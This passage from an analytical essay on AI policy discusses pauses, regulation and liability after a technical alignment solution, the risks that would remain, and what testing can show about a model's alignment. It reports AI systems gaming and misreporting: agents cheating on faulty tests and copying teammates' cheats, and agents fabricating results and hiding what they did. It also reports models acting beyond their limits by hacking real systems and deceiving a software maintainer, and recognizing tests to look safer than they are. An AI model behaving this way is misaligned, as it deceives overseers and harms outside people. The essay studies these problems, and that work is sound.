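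How serious this drawback is depends on who enforces the policy and what they have to watch. Carlsmith sees little danger in a national regulator that can stop a project but builds no AI itself, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making any. He worries much more about plans that merge all development into one project or rely on one country's military dominance. He also finds policing research on algorithms far more frightening than policing chips, because catching a few people developing better training methods would require such intrusive surveillance. A law requiring the alignment method would also need enforcement, so replacing a pause with such a law would reduce this drawback but not eliminate it.

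Critics also fear that careful countries and companies would lose ground to careless ones. Belrose expected the least cautious researchers to join labs based in countries without a pause, in some cases working remotely from home, while the governments of those countries invested in getting ahead. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up a little over two years after the leader stopped, and a rival with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. Algorithmic research might slow down during a pause, but it could also speed up if AI systems did the research.

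Whether a pause also binds rivals makes a large difference here. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, supports a global pause but opposes "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA), his name for calls for careful companies to stop regardless of what others do. If a global pause proves impossible, he wants the careful companies to be ahead so that they can use their lead for alignment research at the last moment. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that this fallback matters but doubts that moderate forms of unilateral pause would damage it. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop training, move its staff to alignment and product work, and start again if nobody follows. This would limit how far the company fell behind, but Irving concedes that such a decision would require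 acting on ambiguous evidence, which companies rarely do.

Some signs suggest that others might follow. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed, according to The Conversation's *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026).

If only careful developers used the solution, losing their lead would do more harm, because a general pause would hold back the safest systems while less careful rivals caught up. This is a good reason to let developers who use the method proceed, but not to lift the restriction for everyone.

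The last fear is that a pause would never end. The LessWrong user wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI advances quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and that a pause would scare them away, leaving progress to depend on slow improvements in computer chips. In wolajacy's view, never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk. The researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear baffling. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to have the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe.

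Grace seems right about a pause that people adopt to solve alignment. A convincing solution would be very good news for AI investors, and chips would be cheaper by then. Belrose had also warned of the opposite problem, that lifting a pause all at once would cause a dangerous jump in capability. She calculated that AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause if chip development continued at its past rate. A pause could fail in either way, but the more one expects development to restart quickly, the less reason there is to fear that it will never restart. Fear of a permanent pause is more reasonable when supporters want the pause to be permanent. Alexander's description of a global pause includes the option to "fortify" it so that it can last indefinitely.

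Belrose also argued that a pause would set back alignment research by confining it to weak models, which at the time meant GPT-4 or anything less capable. Bostrom likewise expects the fastest safety progress to come soon after the most capable systems exist, when researchers can study them directly. This is an important objection to starting a pause too early, but it gives little reason to lift one after researchers have found a solution.

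### Why a solution could justify stricter rules

A law cannot usefully require a precaution that nobody has invented. The United States began requiring seat belts in new cars in the late 1960s, when manufacturers already knew how to make them and many drivers still went without them. Before anyone knows how to align a superintelligent system, a government can forbid developers to build one or tell them to do their best. Once somebody has a method, the main task moves from research to adoption, and the government can require the method and check that developers comply.

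Carlsmith thinks that companies risking everyone's lives should have to justify their safety in at least as much detail as the operators of nuclear plants and commercial aircraft. He would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that a project met clear standards. Such a law would in effect ban superintelligence until someone found a working method for making it safe. Compliance would then be an ordinary business expense, and people who had opposed licensing because no project could meet the standards would no longer have that objection.

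Liability would change in a similar way. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Suppose skipping the alignment method saves a developer $50 million and adds a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so by Hand's test the developer is negligent. Before the method existed, a developer could have argued that no such precaution was available. But because nobody can sue after human extinction, damages are a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes.

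A solution could also make voluntary restraint harder to sustain. Carlsmith imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. He supposes that the risk of extinction is 50% if one rushes alone, and eventually 10% if neither does. Suppose, for illustration, that a country values a world it leads at 100, a world it shares with its rival at 60, and extinction at 0. If its rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 and holding back is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54, so it prefers to hold back too.

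Now suppose a new method cuts those risks to 5% and 1%. Rushing is then worth 95, and holding back only about 59. Fear of extinction had kept the two countries from racing, and the method has mostly removed that fear. The values are invented, but any country that preferred leading to sharing would have the same incentive once the risk was low enough. In a race, both countries would be tempted to skip the parts of the method that slowed them down, which would bring back some of the danger. They would then have more need than before of a binding agreement to use the method.

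People who favor few rules reasonably object that companies will adopt the method anyway if it is cheap and makes products better, and that a law naming a particular technique may keep them from replacing it with a better one. Regulators could partly avoid that problem by requiring a result and letting developers choose how to reach it, but if they could not measure the result, they might have to prescribe the technique after all. Requiring the method is most clearly justified when skipping it would save a company money and the harm would fall on other people.

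### What partial progress would justify

Progress is more likely to come in pieces than as a single breakthrough, and policy need not loosen with every piece. In Bostrom's model, safety progress favors an early launch if it is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low enough to accept, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest delays come in between. So if stalled alignment research began to make steady progress, a longer pause could become worthwhile. The exception is when the initial risk is extremely high and progress is negligible. Then the best choice in the model is never to launch, and faster progress would make a temporary ban better than a permanent one.

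A partial solution could justify loosening the rules for the systems it covers. For example, if a method worked reliably on models up to about human ability, regulators could shorten the alignment tests for those models while keeping a ban on superintelligence. Carlsmith favors this kind of arrangement, in which restraint applies again at each new level of capability, over a single pause that ends when someone declares the problem solved.

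Policymakers would also need to watch how people responded to safer models. If a method made serious failures ten times rarer per task, but companies then gave their agents twenty times as much unsupervised work, the total number of failures would double.

### Positions that no finding would change

Some people oppose restraint because they consider existential risk from AI silly or very unlikely. Carlsmith suggests asking them what would change their minds, and what they would then think of restraint. Supporters of restriction should likewise say which findings about alignment would lead them to accept looser rules.

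Someone who answers "none" may still be talking about risk. Belrose would oppose a global pause even if it were feasible, because she thinks enforcing it would raise the risk of permanent tyranny too much. Worse news about alignment might not change her position much, but evidence that inspectors could enforce a treaty without sweeping new powers should. Mowshowitz, on the other side, thinks building superintelligence could end in disaster even if alignment is solved. He could consistently support a ban after a solution, as long as he defended it by citing the dangers that remain.

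Someone who would keep the ban even if all the dangers were gone holds a different kind of view, perhaps that humans should remain the most capable beings on Earth, or that no company has the right to change that without the public's consent. Someone who would reject every restriction, however great the danger, defends a principle about liberty or the limits of government. Both are legitimate political positions that voters may well share. But people who hold them cannot also cite how hard or easy alignment is as their reason, and a legislator should give their views the same weight after a breakthrough as before it.

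## Risks that would remain after a technical solution

Even if developers had a cheap way to align any model with their intentions, people could be harmed by developers who did not use it, users with bad aims, whoever controlled the best systems, or changes that nobody intended. Each of these risks is a reason for a different policy.

### Developers who do not use the method

*AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* claims that aligning a powerful AI would not reduce existential risk at all. It argues that one unaligned system capable of taking over would be enough for a catastrophe, that somebody will eventually build one unless something stops them, and that an aligned system that merely behaves well would not stop them.

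Yudkowsky's answer was a "pivotal act", in which the first aligned superintelligence would do something drastic, such as melting all the world's GPUs (the chips that train and run AI), to prevent a second, unsafe one. The leading labs do not appear to be planning anything like this. The essay concludes that governments would have to keep superintelligence away from almost everyone even after alignment was solved. It adds that a government able to do that could also keep superintelligence away from the leading labs, and so prevent extinction without any alignment research.

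A commenter objected that aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as people across nearly all intellectual work) could detect and stop dangerous rivals. The essay's author replied that only a state could legally stop people from building such systems, so the aligned AI would just be helping to enforce regulation. Stopping rogue systems that already existed would work only if defense were easier than attack, and the author bets that it will not be.

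The commenter is right that alignment would reduce the risk. If most developers used the method, aligned systems would probably have far more computing power than rogue ones, and could use it to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploited them. But some attacks are harder to defend against. Someone who releases an engineered virus has to succeed only once, while defenders have to produce a vaccine and get it to billions of people. It would therefore still be unsafe to ignore the developers who didn't use the method.

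A government that could restrict almost everyone would probably also find it harder to restrict everyone. A total ban would require the leading companies and countries to give something up, whereas a rule that permitted aligned systems would give them a reason to help enforce it. Countries without such systems might see that rule as a plan to keep them weak. If some developers don't adopt the alignment method, that is therefore a reason to enforce it everywhere, not to stop the developers who comply.

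A less complete solution would make enforcement harder. *Alignment is not enough* distinguishes a method that works on any model from one that guarantees alignment only up to some level of capability. A company could adopt the second kind and then, to win customers, make its model more capable than the guarantee covers. Regulators would have to check both that developers used the method and that they stayed within its limits.

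### Misuse of obedient systems

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines how better alignment may make AI more useful to people who would use it to do harm. A dictator, for example, can do little with a system that ignores his instructions. A misaligned AGI might seize power for itself, but an aligned one might help its operators seize it.

Some philosophers think alignment necessarily increases the risk of misuse, because a completely aligned AGI, by definition, does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree. An AGI that serves only one group exposes everyone else to misuse, but one that serves every being whose interests matter morally could in principle reduce the risks of both misuse and misalignment.

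They are less hopeful about practice, because the techniques that make models helpful will work for almost any purpose. In constitutional AI, for example, a model is trained on feedback from another model that follows written principles. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that this method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone able to retrain a model can cheaply undo that. The most direct danger comes from a system's own designers, or from a government that coerces them.

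The best objection is that a superhuman agent with the goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this, but they doubt that developers would reliably build such an agent. Customers want assistants that do as they ask. Many safety researchers also want systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct or redirect them, and a criminal who gained control of a corrigible system could redirect it too. But corrigibility and resistance to misuse conflict less than this suggests, because a model could let authorized people switch it off or retrain it and still refuse to help anyone build a weapon. It would be harder to prevent those authorized people from training the refusal away.

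A model also cannot refuse malicious users it has no way to recognize. Großmann cites a game-theoretic result by Mattsson and colleagues (2026) that if an AI cannot tell benign users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the benign users also helps the malicious ones. Großmann imagines a small group of hackers who would normally give up on a target because they don't know its software. An aligned AI explains the architecture, interprets some logs and adapts a piece of code for them. A company securing its own network might ask for the same things, and no single answer breaks a rule, but the group can now carry out the attack.

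This argument supports controlling who can use dangerous abilities, for instance with customer identity checks, protection against model theft and limits on publishing the most capable models. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also recommend independent risk assessments before release and clearer liability, because these would probably reduce misuse without making misalignment more likely. They do not expect the same of extra funding for alignment research. Developers of today's models can restrict a particular ability, such as detailed help with virology. That would be much harder with superintelligence, which by definition could do what a team of expert virologists can. Anyone with unrestricted access to it would have all the dangerous abilities at once.

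### Concentration of power

*Alignment is not enough* raises the question of who should control an aligned AGI. In its scenario, a technology company called Onus announces such a system tomorrow. Onus has a certificate, based on proofs, tests and inspection of the model, that the system will do what Onus intends without unexpected side effects.

Onus's leaders are unelected and have obligations to shareholders, so the essay recommends transferring control to a more legitimate body. One possibility is a council of powerful states, including the United States and China, that would have to agree unanimously to every use. Each member would hold part of a secret key, and the AGI would stay idle unless they all agreed. The members would presumably approve cancer research but might well block military uses.

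Setting up such a council would take a long time, which Onus might not have. Foreign governments and criminals would try to steal the AGI. The American government might seize it on national security grounds, and a competitor could have its own within months. The essay concludes that people need to plan the transfer before anyone builds the system.

Onus could ask the AGI for a plan, but the public would have good reason to distrust a plan from Onus and its AGI. If a government came to seize the AGI, Onus could probably keep it only by using or threatening force, which would be extremely illegitimate.

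Another reply is that Onus could wait and do nothing drastic. The essay answers with a story in which you run Onus and ask the AGI for treatments for the hundred deadliest diseases. It finds them, but health systems are slow to adopt them, so you have it devise a plan to pressure officials, which includes some minor threats. You then notice that poverty causes a lot of ill health, and you go into politics to change that. You mean well at each step, but by the end you have created new global institutions and remade much of the world as you think best.

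The story is convincing about temptation but less convincing that nobody would stop Onus, since courts, voters and rival companies hardly appear in it. These checks would matter less if Onus were far ahead of everyone else, but such a lead would also leave more time to set up a legitimate body. Every member of the proposed council would have a veto, so a state that wanted to use AGI for something the others opposed would have a strong reason to build its own. The council would therefore also need the power to stop new projects, and Belrose feared that a body with that much power could become a tyranny.

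Someone could also use AI to take over a single country, in a coup that would depend on alignment having worked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and people can refuse orders. A president who replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him would not have that problem. A developer might secretly train its models to favor its chief executive and then sell them to the army. Or a few officials might deny everyone else access to the best model for planning and cyberattacks.

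One safeguard is to align such systems with the law rather than with whoever gives the orders, so that they refuse to help with a coup. Courts, legislatures and opposition parties could also use aligned AI to defend themselves. These are good safeguards if they are in place before a coup begins, which supports requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders, having outsiders search models for hidden loyalties, and preventing any one person from directing the most capable systems alone. Wider access to these systems would also help, but it would give more people the chance to misuse them.

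### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose power even if nobody set out to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests both because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot function without human work and cooperation. The second reason is easy to miss because every society so far has depended on people in this way.

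Dockworkers can close a port by going on strike, so the port's owner has to listen to them. If AI systems ran the cranes, the dockworkers would lose that power, even if every system did exactly what the owner intended. In the United States, payments for labor have stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies therefore make most of their money by selling to people, who mostly get that money by working. If AI replaced workers, people would lose much of their influence over what the economy produces, unless they received income in some other way.

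Governments could also have less reason to serve their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-powered state to countries that live off oil revenue and so don't depend on taxing their people. In the milder version of their scenario, people stay comfortable but have less and less say. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. Because this loss of influence could be permanent, they count it as an existential catastrophe.

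Competition would make the process hard to resist. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and countries would face the same pressure from their rivals. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz similarly expects people to remove the human from any process once the human no longer contributes to it. He thinks this would happen "even if we solve alignment in every useful sense".

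Kulveit and colleagues argue that society's checks and balances, such as governments restraining companies and voters restraining governments, may not prevent this because influence can also run the other way. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Fixing one problem can also create another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would rely for that income on a state that no longer needed them.

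Pensioners are a stronger counterexample. They do little paid work, yet democratic governments compete for their votes and rarely cut their benefits. This suggests that political rights can protect people whose labor nobody needs. But pensioners live in countries that still need other people to work and to serve in the police and army, so their case is limited evidence about a country that needs nobody. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises another objection, that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A financial crash or a hostile electorate could interrupt it, giving people more time to notice what was happening.

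Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people still have, and they want governments to strengthen human control and keep AI from accumulating too much influence. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence. Since they think modest improvements in AI could be enough to cause this loss, a ban on superintelligence would slow it but might not prevent it. Their argument supports such a ban less strongly than it supports limits on how institutions use AI, particularly in courts, police forces and armies, where human discretion has protected people from abuse.

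### Harm from interacting systems

Großmann's warning about aligned systems that interact applies even when nobody misbehaves. Filing an objection to a building project used to take an evening, which kept the number manageable. If AI wrote objections in seconds, thousands of residents could each file an honest one, and the planning office could no longer read them all. The office would probably need to change its procedures or use AI to sort the objections, rather than rely on a rule about training models.

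It is less clear whether agents that behave well alone start to behave badly in groups. The largest study of this, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which rejected every correct solution. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code that special-cased the test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could therefore act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by making its code return the wrong answer that the test expected.

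In some experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, where an automatic check labeled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. The results below are for the agents that ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, about four-fifths of the total.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before any teammate had submitted work | 33% |
| After seeing only honest work by teammates | 4% |
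| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| On a new problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on an earlier one | 70% |
| On a new problem, after starting the earlier one with an empty record | 32% |

A single sentence in the team instructions, saying that code which passed the visible tests would count as accepted, caused the 33% in the second row. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive the sentence.

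Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and every agent could see the work of six neighbors. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

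Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents still cheated if the record had not labeled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had already accepted it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so copying remained common.

These results show that testing agents alone can badly underestimate how often they will cheat in a team. They do not show that individually aligned agents fail together, because there is little reason to think these agents were aligned. Some of them cheated alone, and a single sentence about acceptance made many more do so. The agents that copied a teammate were also breaking an explicit instruction, so they were misaligned with the person who gave it. The strongest candidate for an aligned model on this task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated,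 and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown a teammate's accepted cheat.

One model's good record on one kind of task doesn't prove that aligned models stay aligned when they work together either. Vaid notes that another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they provide little evidence of how often cheating would begin in ordinary use. None of the other studies that Großmann cites establishes that its agents were fully aligned before they interacted, as Großmann acknowledges.

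A technical solution for teams of agents would have to keep each agent honest even when its teammates were not, and a regulator could reasonably refuse to call anything less a solution for that use. Vaid suggests that, in the meantime, systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, which companies could do now at little cost.

### Moral mistakes and the treatment of AI

An AI that does what people want will help them do wrong if they want the wrong things. If engineers in 1800 had aligned a superintelligence with the values of a slaveholding government, it might have kept slavery going much longer. People today may be making moral mistakes, perhaps in how they treat animals, that will be as obvious to their descendants as the wrongness of slavery is now.

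Whether a mistake becomes permanent depends partly on the kind of alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, in which a system shares people's goals as they are now, from dynamic alignment, in which it keeps following those goals as they change. A powerful system with fixed goals could keep enforcing today's values after people had rejected them. A system that adapts would allow for moral progress, but whoever controlled it could also redirect it to worse purposes.

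Aligned AI might help people notice their moral errors, for example by finding contradictions in their views. *Alignment is not enough* argues that companies probably would not build an AI to give firm moral advice, since their chatbots tend to avoid taking sides on contested questions. Even good advice would help only those willing to take it. The risk of moral error is therefore a reason to keep major decisions reversible, and a reason to delay mainly when a decision could not be undone.

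People might also wrong the AI systems themselves. A system built to want only to serve its users would be aligned with its developer's intentions, but if it could suffer, its willingness to serve would not show that the developer had treated it acceptably. Nobody has established that AI systems feel anything, and protecting them could interfere with the monitoring and retraining that keep people safe. These are good reasons not to grant AI systems broad rights now, but they are not reasons to avoid research on the question or precautions that take little money or effort. Someone who thought conscious AI was likely could go further and oppose running millions of copies of such systems until people knew more.

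### Whether people should hand decisions to aligned AI

Even if people could trust AI to decide well, they would still have to choose how much to let it decide. That choice became a subject of public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees had come to think that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems.

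The argument for handing decisions to AI is that bad decisions kill people. If self-driving cars prove much safer than human drivers, people who insist on driving will cause avoidable deaths, and the same may one day be true of people who insist on making the decisions in medicine or disaster response. Mills reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that people would want AI to take over decisions on which lives depend, and that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

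Rivals objected strongly. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to keep "agency over the future". Critics fear that each decision people hand over to AI will make it easier to hand over the next.

Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should surrender free will to AI and that it was "absurd" to suggest he did. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared giving that up for efficiency to accepting autocracy. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills,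 2026) also quotes him accusing rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

These companies compete, and Mills relied on unnamed sources for the views inside Anthropic, so the exchange is weak evidence of what any of the companies would do. In public, Amodei and Altman both oppose government by AI, while their companies sell systems that take on more and more human work. The disagreement is over when handing tasks to AI becomes government by AI.

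Amodei's distinction works well for cars. The passenger chooses the destination, and a legislature can change the traffic rules or take the cars off the road. It works less well when one AI decides who receives disability benefits, another sets bail, and a third assigns hospital beds. Each performs a single task, but together they do much of what a government does. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about competition, a society could reach that point without voting on it. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. They might then keep the legal right to overrule AI without knowing when to use it.

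A sensible rule would protect people's authority over decisions without requiring them to make every decision themselves. Elected officials could let an AI assign hospital beds, for instance, as long as they could change its priorities and enough staff still knew how to run the wards without it. Letting an AI make laws or decide when to use force would need stricter limits, because people might be unable to take those decisions back.

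### A pause, separate rules or help from AI

Some supporters of a global pause call these dangers "post-alignment problems" and think a pause is the best response to all of them. They argue that a single unsolved problem could ruin the future even if most of the others were solved, and that more time would help with every problem at once, including alignment.

Suppose there are six such problems and people have an independent 90% chance of solving each one in time. The chance of solving all six is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If a pause raised each chance to 95%, the chance of solving all six would rise to about 74%, a large gain from a single policy.

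Supporters of a pause accept that getting every major country to agree to one would be very hard, but argue that quickly solving every problem that remains after alignment would be harder. But this assumes that people would use the extra time well, that the problems are unrelated, and that anything short of a full solution is a disaster. Better institutions could reduce several of the dangers together, and a partial remedy for misuse could save many lives. A pause on superintelligence would also leave existing models in use, so fraud, cyberattacks and the replacement of workers would continue. Once alignment was really solved, waiting would delay any cures that superintelligence could provide.

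Others prefer a separate rule for each danger. Such rules cost less, and governments can begin with them now. Großmann warns that waiting for a solution to alignment could delay measures that people already need, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise put more weight on governance than on narrow technical fixes. The weakness is that each danger needs a rule that works. Identity checks and security requirements are plausible rules against misuse, but nobody has a comparable rule against gradual disempowerment.

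A third group expects aligned AI to solve the remaining problems. It could probably help a lot with the technical ones, such as detecting new pathogens or securing software. It might also design a better constitution than any human committee could, but people would still have to decide whether to adopt it, and the company that owned the AI would have an obvious interest in their decision. Supporters of a pause add that somebody has to control the AI while it works on these problems, so at least the question of who controls it has to be settled first.

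After a technical solution, the best reason for delay is the question of who would control the first superintelligence. Governments can strengthen rules against misuse as they learn from smaller incidents, and they can change how courts or hospitals use AI. But they may have no second chance to decide who controls a system that could overpower them. If there were no acceptable arrangement for controlling it when the technical method was ready, a government would have good grounds to hold back that system while allowing less powerful aligned systems into use.

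## What testing can and cannot show about a model's alignment

Before a government could relax a rule because a model was aligned, someone would have to find out whether the model was aligned. The impossibility results rule out a general proof, so developers and regulators have to judge from evidence. They can test the model's behavior, check whether auditors find flaws that researchers planted, study the model's internals, or look at how it has behaved in use.

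### Four kinds of evidence

In a behavioral test, a tester gives the model an opportunity to misbehave and watches what it does. To test the bookkeeper's agent, someone could hand it a ledger with a gap that no honest entry would close. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, considers this significantly harder than testing ability, because the tester has to establish what a model will do, not just what it can do. If the agent passes, the tester can rule out that it often invents entries in similar situations. It might still invent them if a manager pressed for a particular profit.

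Researchers can test auditors by training a flaw into a model on purpose and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. Such models are called "model organisms". Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes one project in which researchers gave a model invented documents about a kind of AI that flatters the system scoring it. They then trained the model to show some of the habits in the documents, and it picked up the others without further training. If auditors find most planted flaws and then find none in an ordinary model, that model is unlikely to have flaws of those kinds. But a flaw that arose by accident could be harder to find than any that researchers knew how to plant.

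Interpretability researchers look for signs of a model's aims in its internal computations. Hubinger expects this work to become more important because more capable models can get better at acting aligned during tests, but won't clearly get better at keeping signs of the pretense out of their thoughts. A commenter on his post doubted this, citing early evidence that models are increasingly able to manipulate their own thoughts. The commenter also expected that using interpretability findings as a training signal would make it harder to stop models from disguising their thinking. If researchers find no signs of deceptive thinking, they can at best rule out the kinds they know how to recognize, on the inputs they examined.

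A good record in use rules out frequent failures that people notice, but the record so far is not clean. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR reported in May 2026 on the agents that four leading developers were using internally. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by fabricating results or hiding what they had done.

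Failures also go unrecorded if nobody looks in the right place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. The search found three cases but missed a set of transcripts, and staff discovered a fourth case, from January, only in August. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring about incidents of that kind, but a model that subtly slanted its advice would leave no telltale web address for a scan to detect.

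### How much a clean record proves

If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is approximately 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once with more than 95% probability, so after *n* trials without a failure, 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the rate.

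| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 3 |

A million trials would be a very large alignment test. A model that passed all of them might still fail 3,000 times a day, or it might never fail, and the tester couldn't tell which from the results.

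The same arithmetic applies to audits. Auditors who found all 20 flaws that researchers had planted could still miss up to 14% of similar flaws.

Aircraft engineers have long faced this limit. Software that flies a passenger jet should fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing could not demonstrate such a rate. By the statistical rule of three, showing it with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000. Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs side by side, because engineers cannot assume that the programs will fail independently. Developers who use one AI model to check another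 face the same difficulty, since two models trained on similar text may well miss the same problems.

AI developers can build up a record of use much faster than aircraft makers can. A model used a billion times a day reaches three billion uses in three days, so its record could soon support a very low upper bound on its failure rate for common tasks. But by then the public has already been exposed to any failures, and the developer will probably replace the model within months and have to start the count again.

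All these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If someone tests the bookkeeping agent on a million tidy ledgers, a firm with messy books can learn very little from the bound. Tests can also differ from real use because the model recognizes the test, has abilities the test never covered, or fails worst in ways too rare to turn up.

### Models that recognize a test

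In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Engineers had programmed the cars to do this, but a model could learn something similar by itself if training rewarded good behavior mainly in situations that looked like tests.

Evaluation awareness is researchers' term for a model's recognition that it is being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioral tests. The rate was higher in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown.

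How often a model suspects a test matters less than which scenarios make it suspicious. Suppose a model passed a million trials, suspected a test in 290,000 of them, and always behaved well when it did. Only the other 710,000 trials would count as evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, which would raise the upper bound on its failure rate modestly, from 3 to about 4.2 per million. But if the model suspected a test in nearly every scenario about shutdown, the million trials would contain almost no information about how it would react to a real shutdown.

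There is some evidence that awareness of being tested inflates scores. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who trained models further on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. Making tests more realistic should help, but it is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in an isolated test environment had identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline, despite initial countermeasures. Hubinger recommends testing models on records of real, high-stakes work inside AI companies, but he thinks models will eventually recognize even these, because past work differs systematically from future work.

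Awareness can also make a bad result hard to interpret, as AISI found with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In July 2026, AISI had seven models try to break into simulated computer networks. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, as was standard in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs, out of 122, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the model tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a real maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

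AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving outsiders, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. The incident cast serious doubt on the assumption that they did not. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the task harder than AISI intended by leading the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

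Mythos 5 misbehaved in about 21% of its runs, so even 13 independent runs would have had about a 95% chance of revealing the problem. Earlier testers missed it because they had not tested the right situation. The clean results for five of the other models prove little. Those models had 44 runs between them, or about nine each, and nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the defense that Mythos 5 thought the people were part of the simulation. They recreated the test in a simulation and analyzed the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 frequently concluded that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

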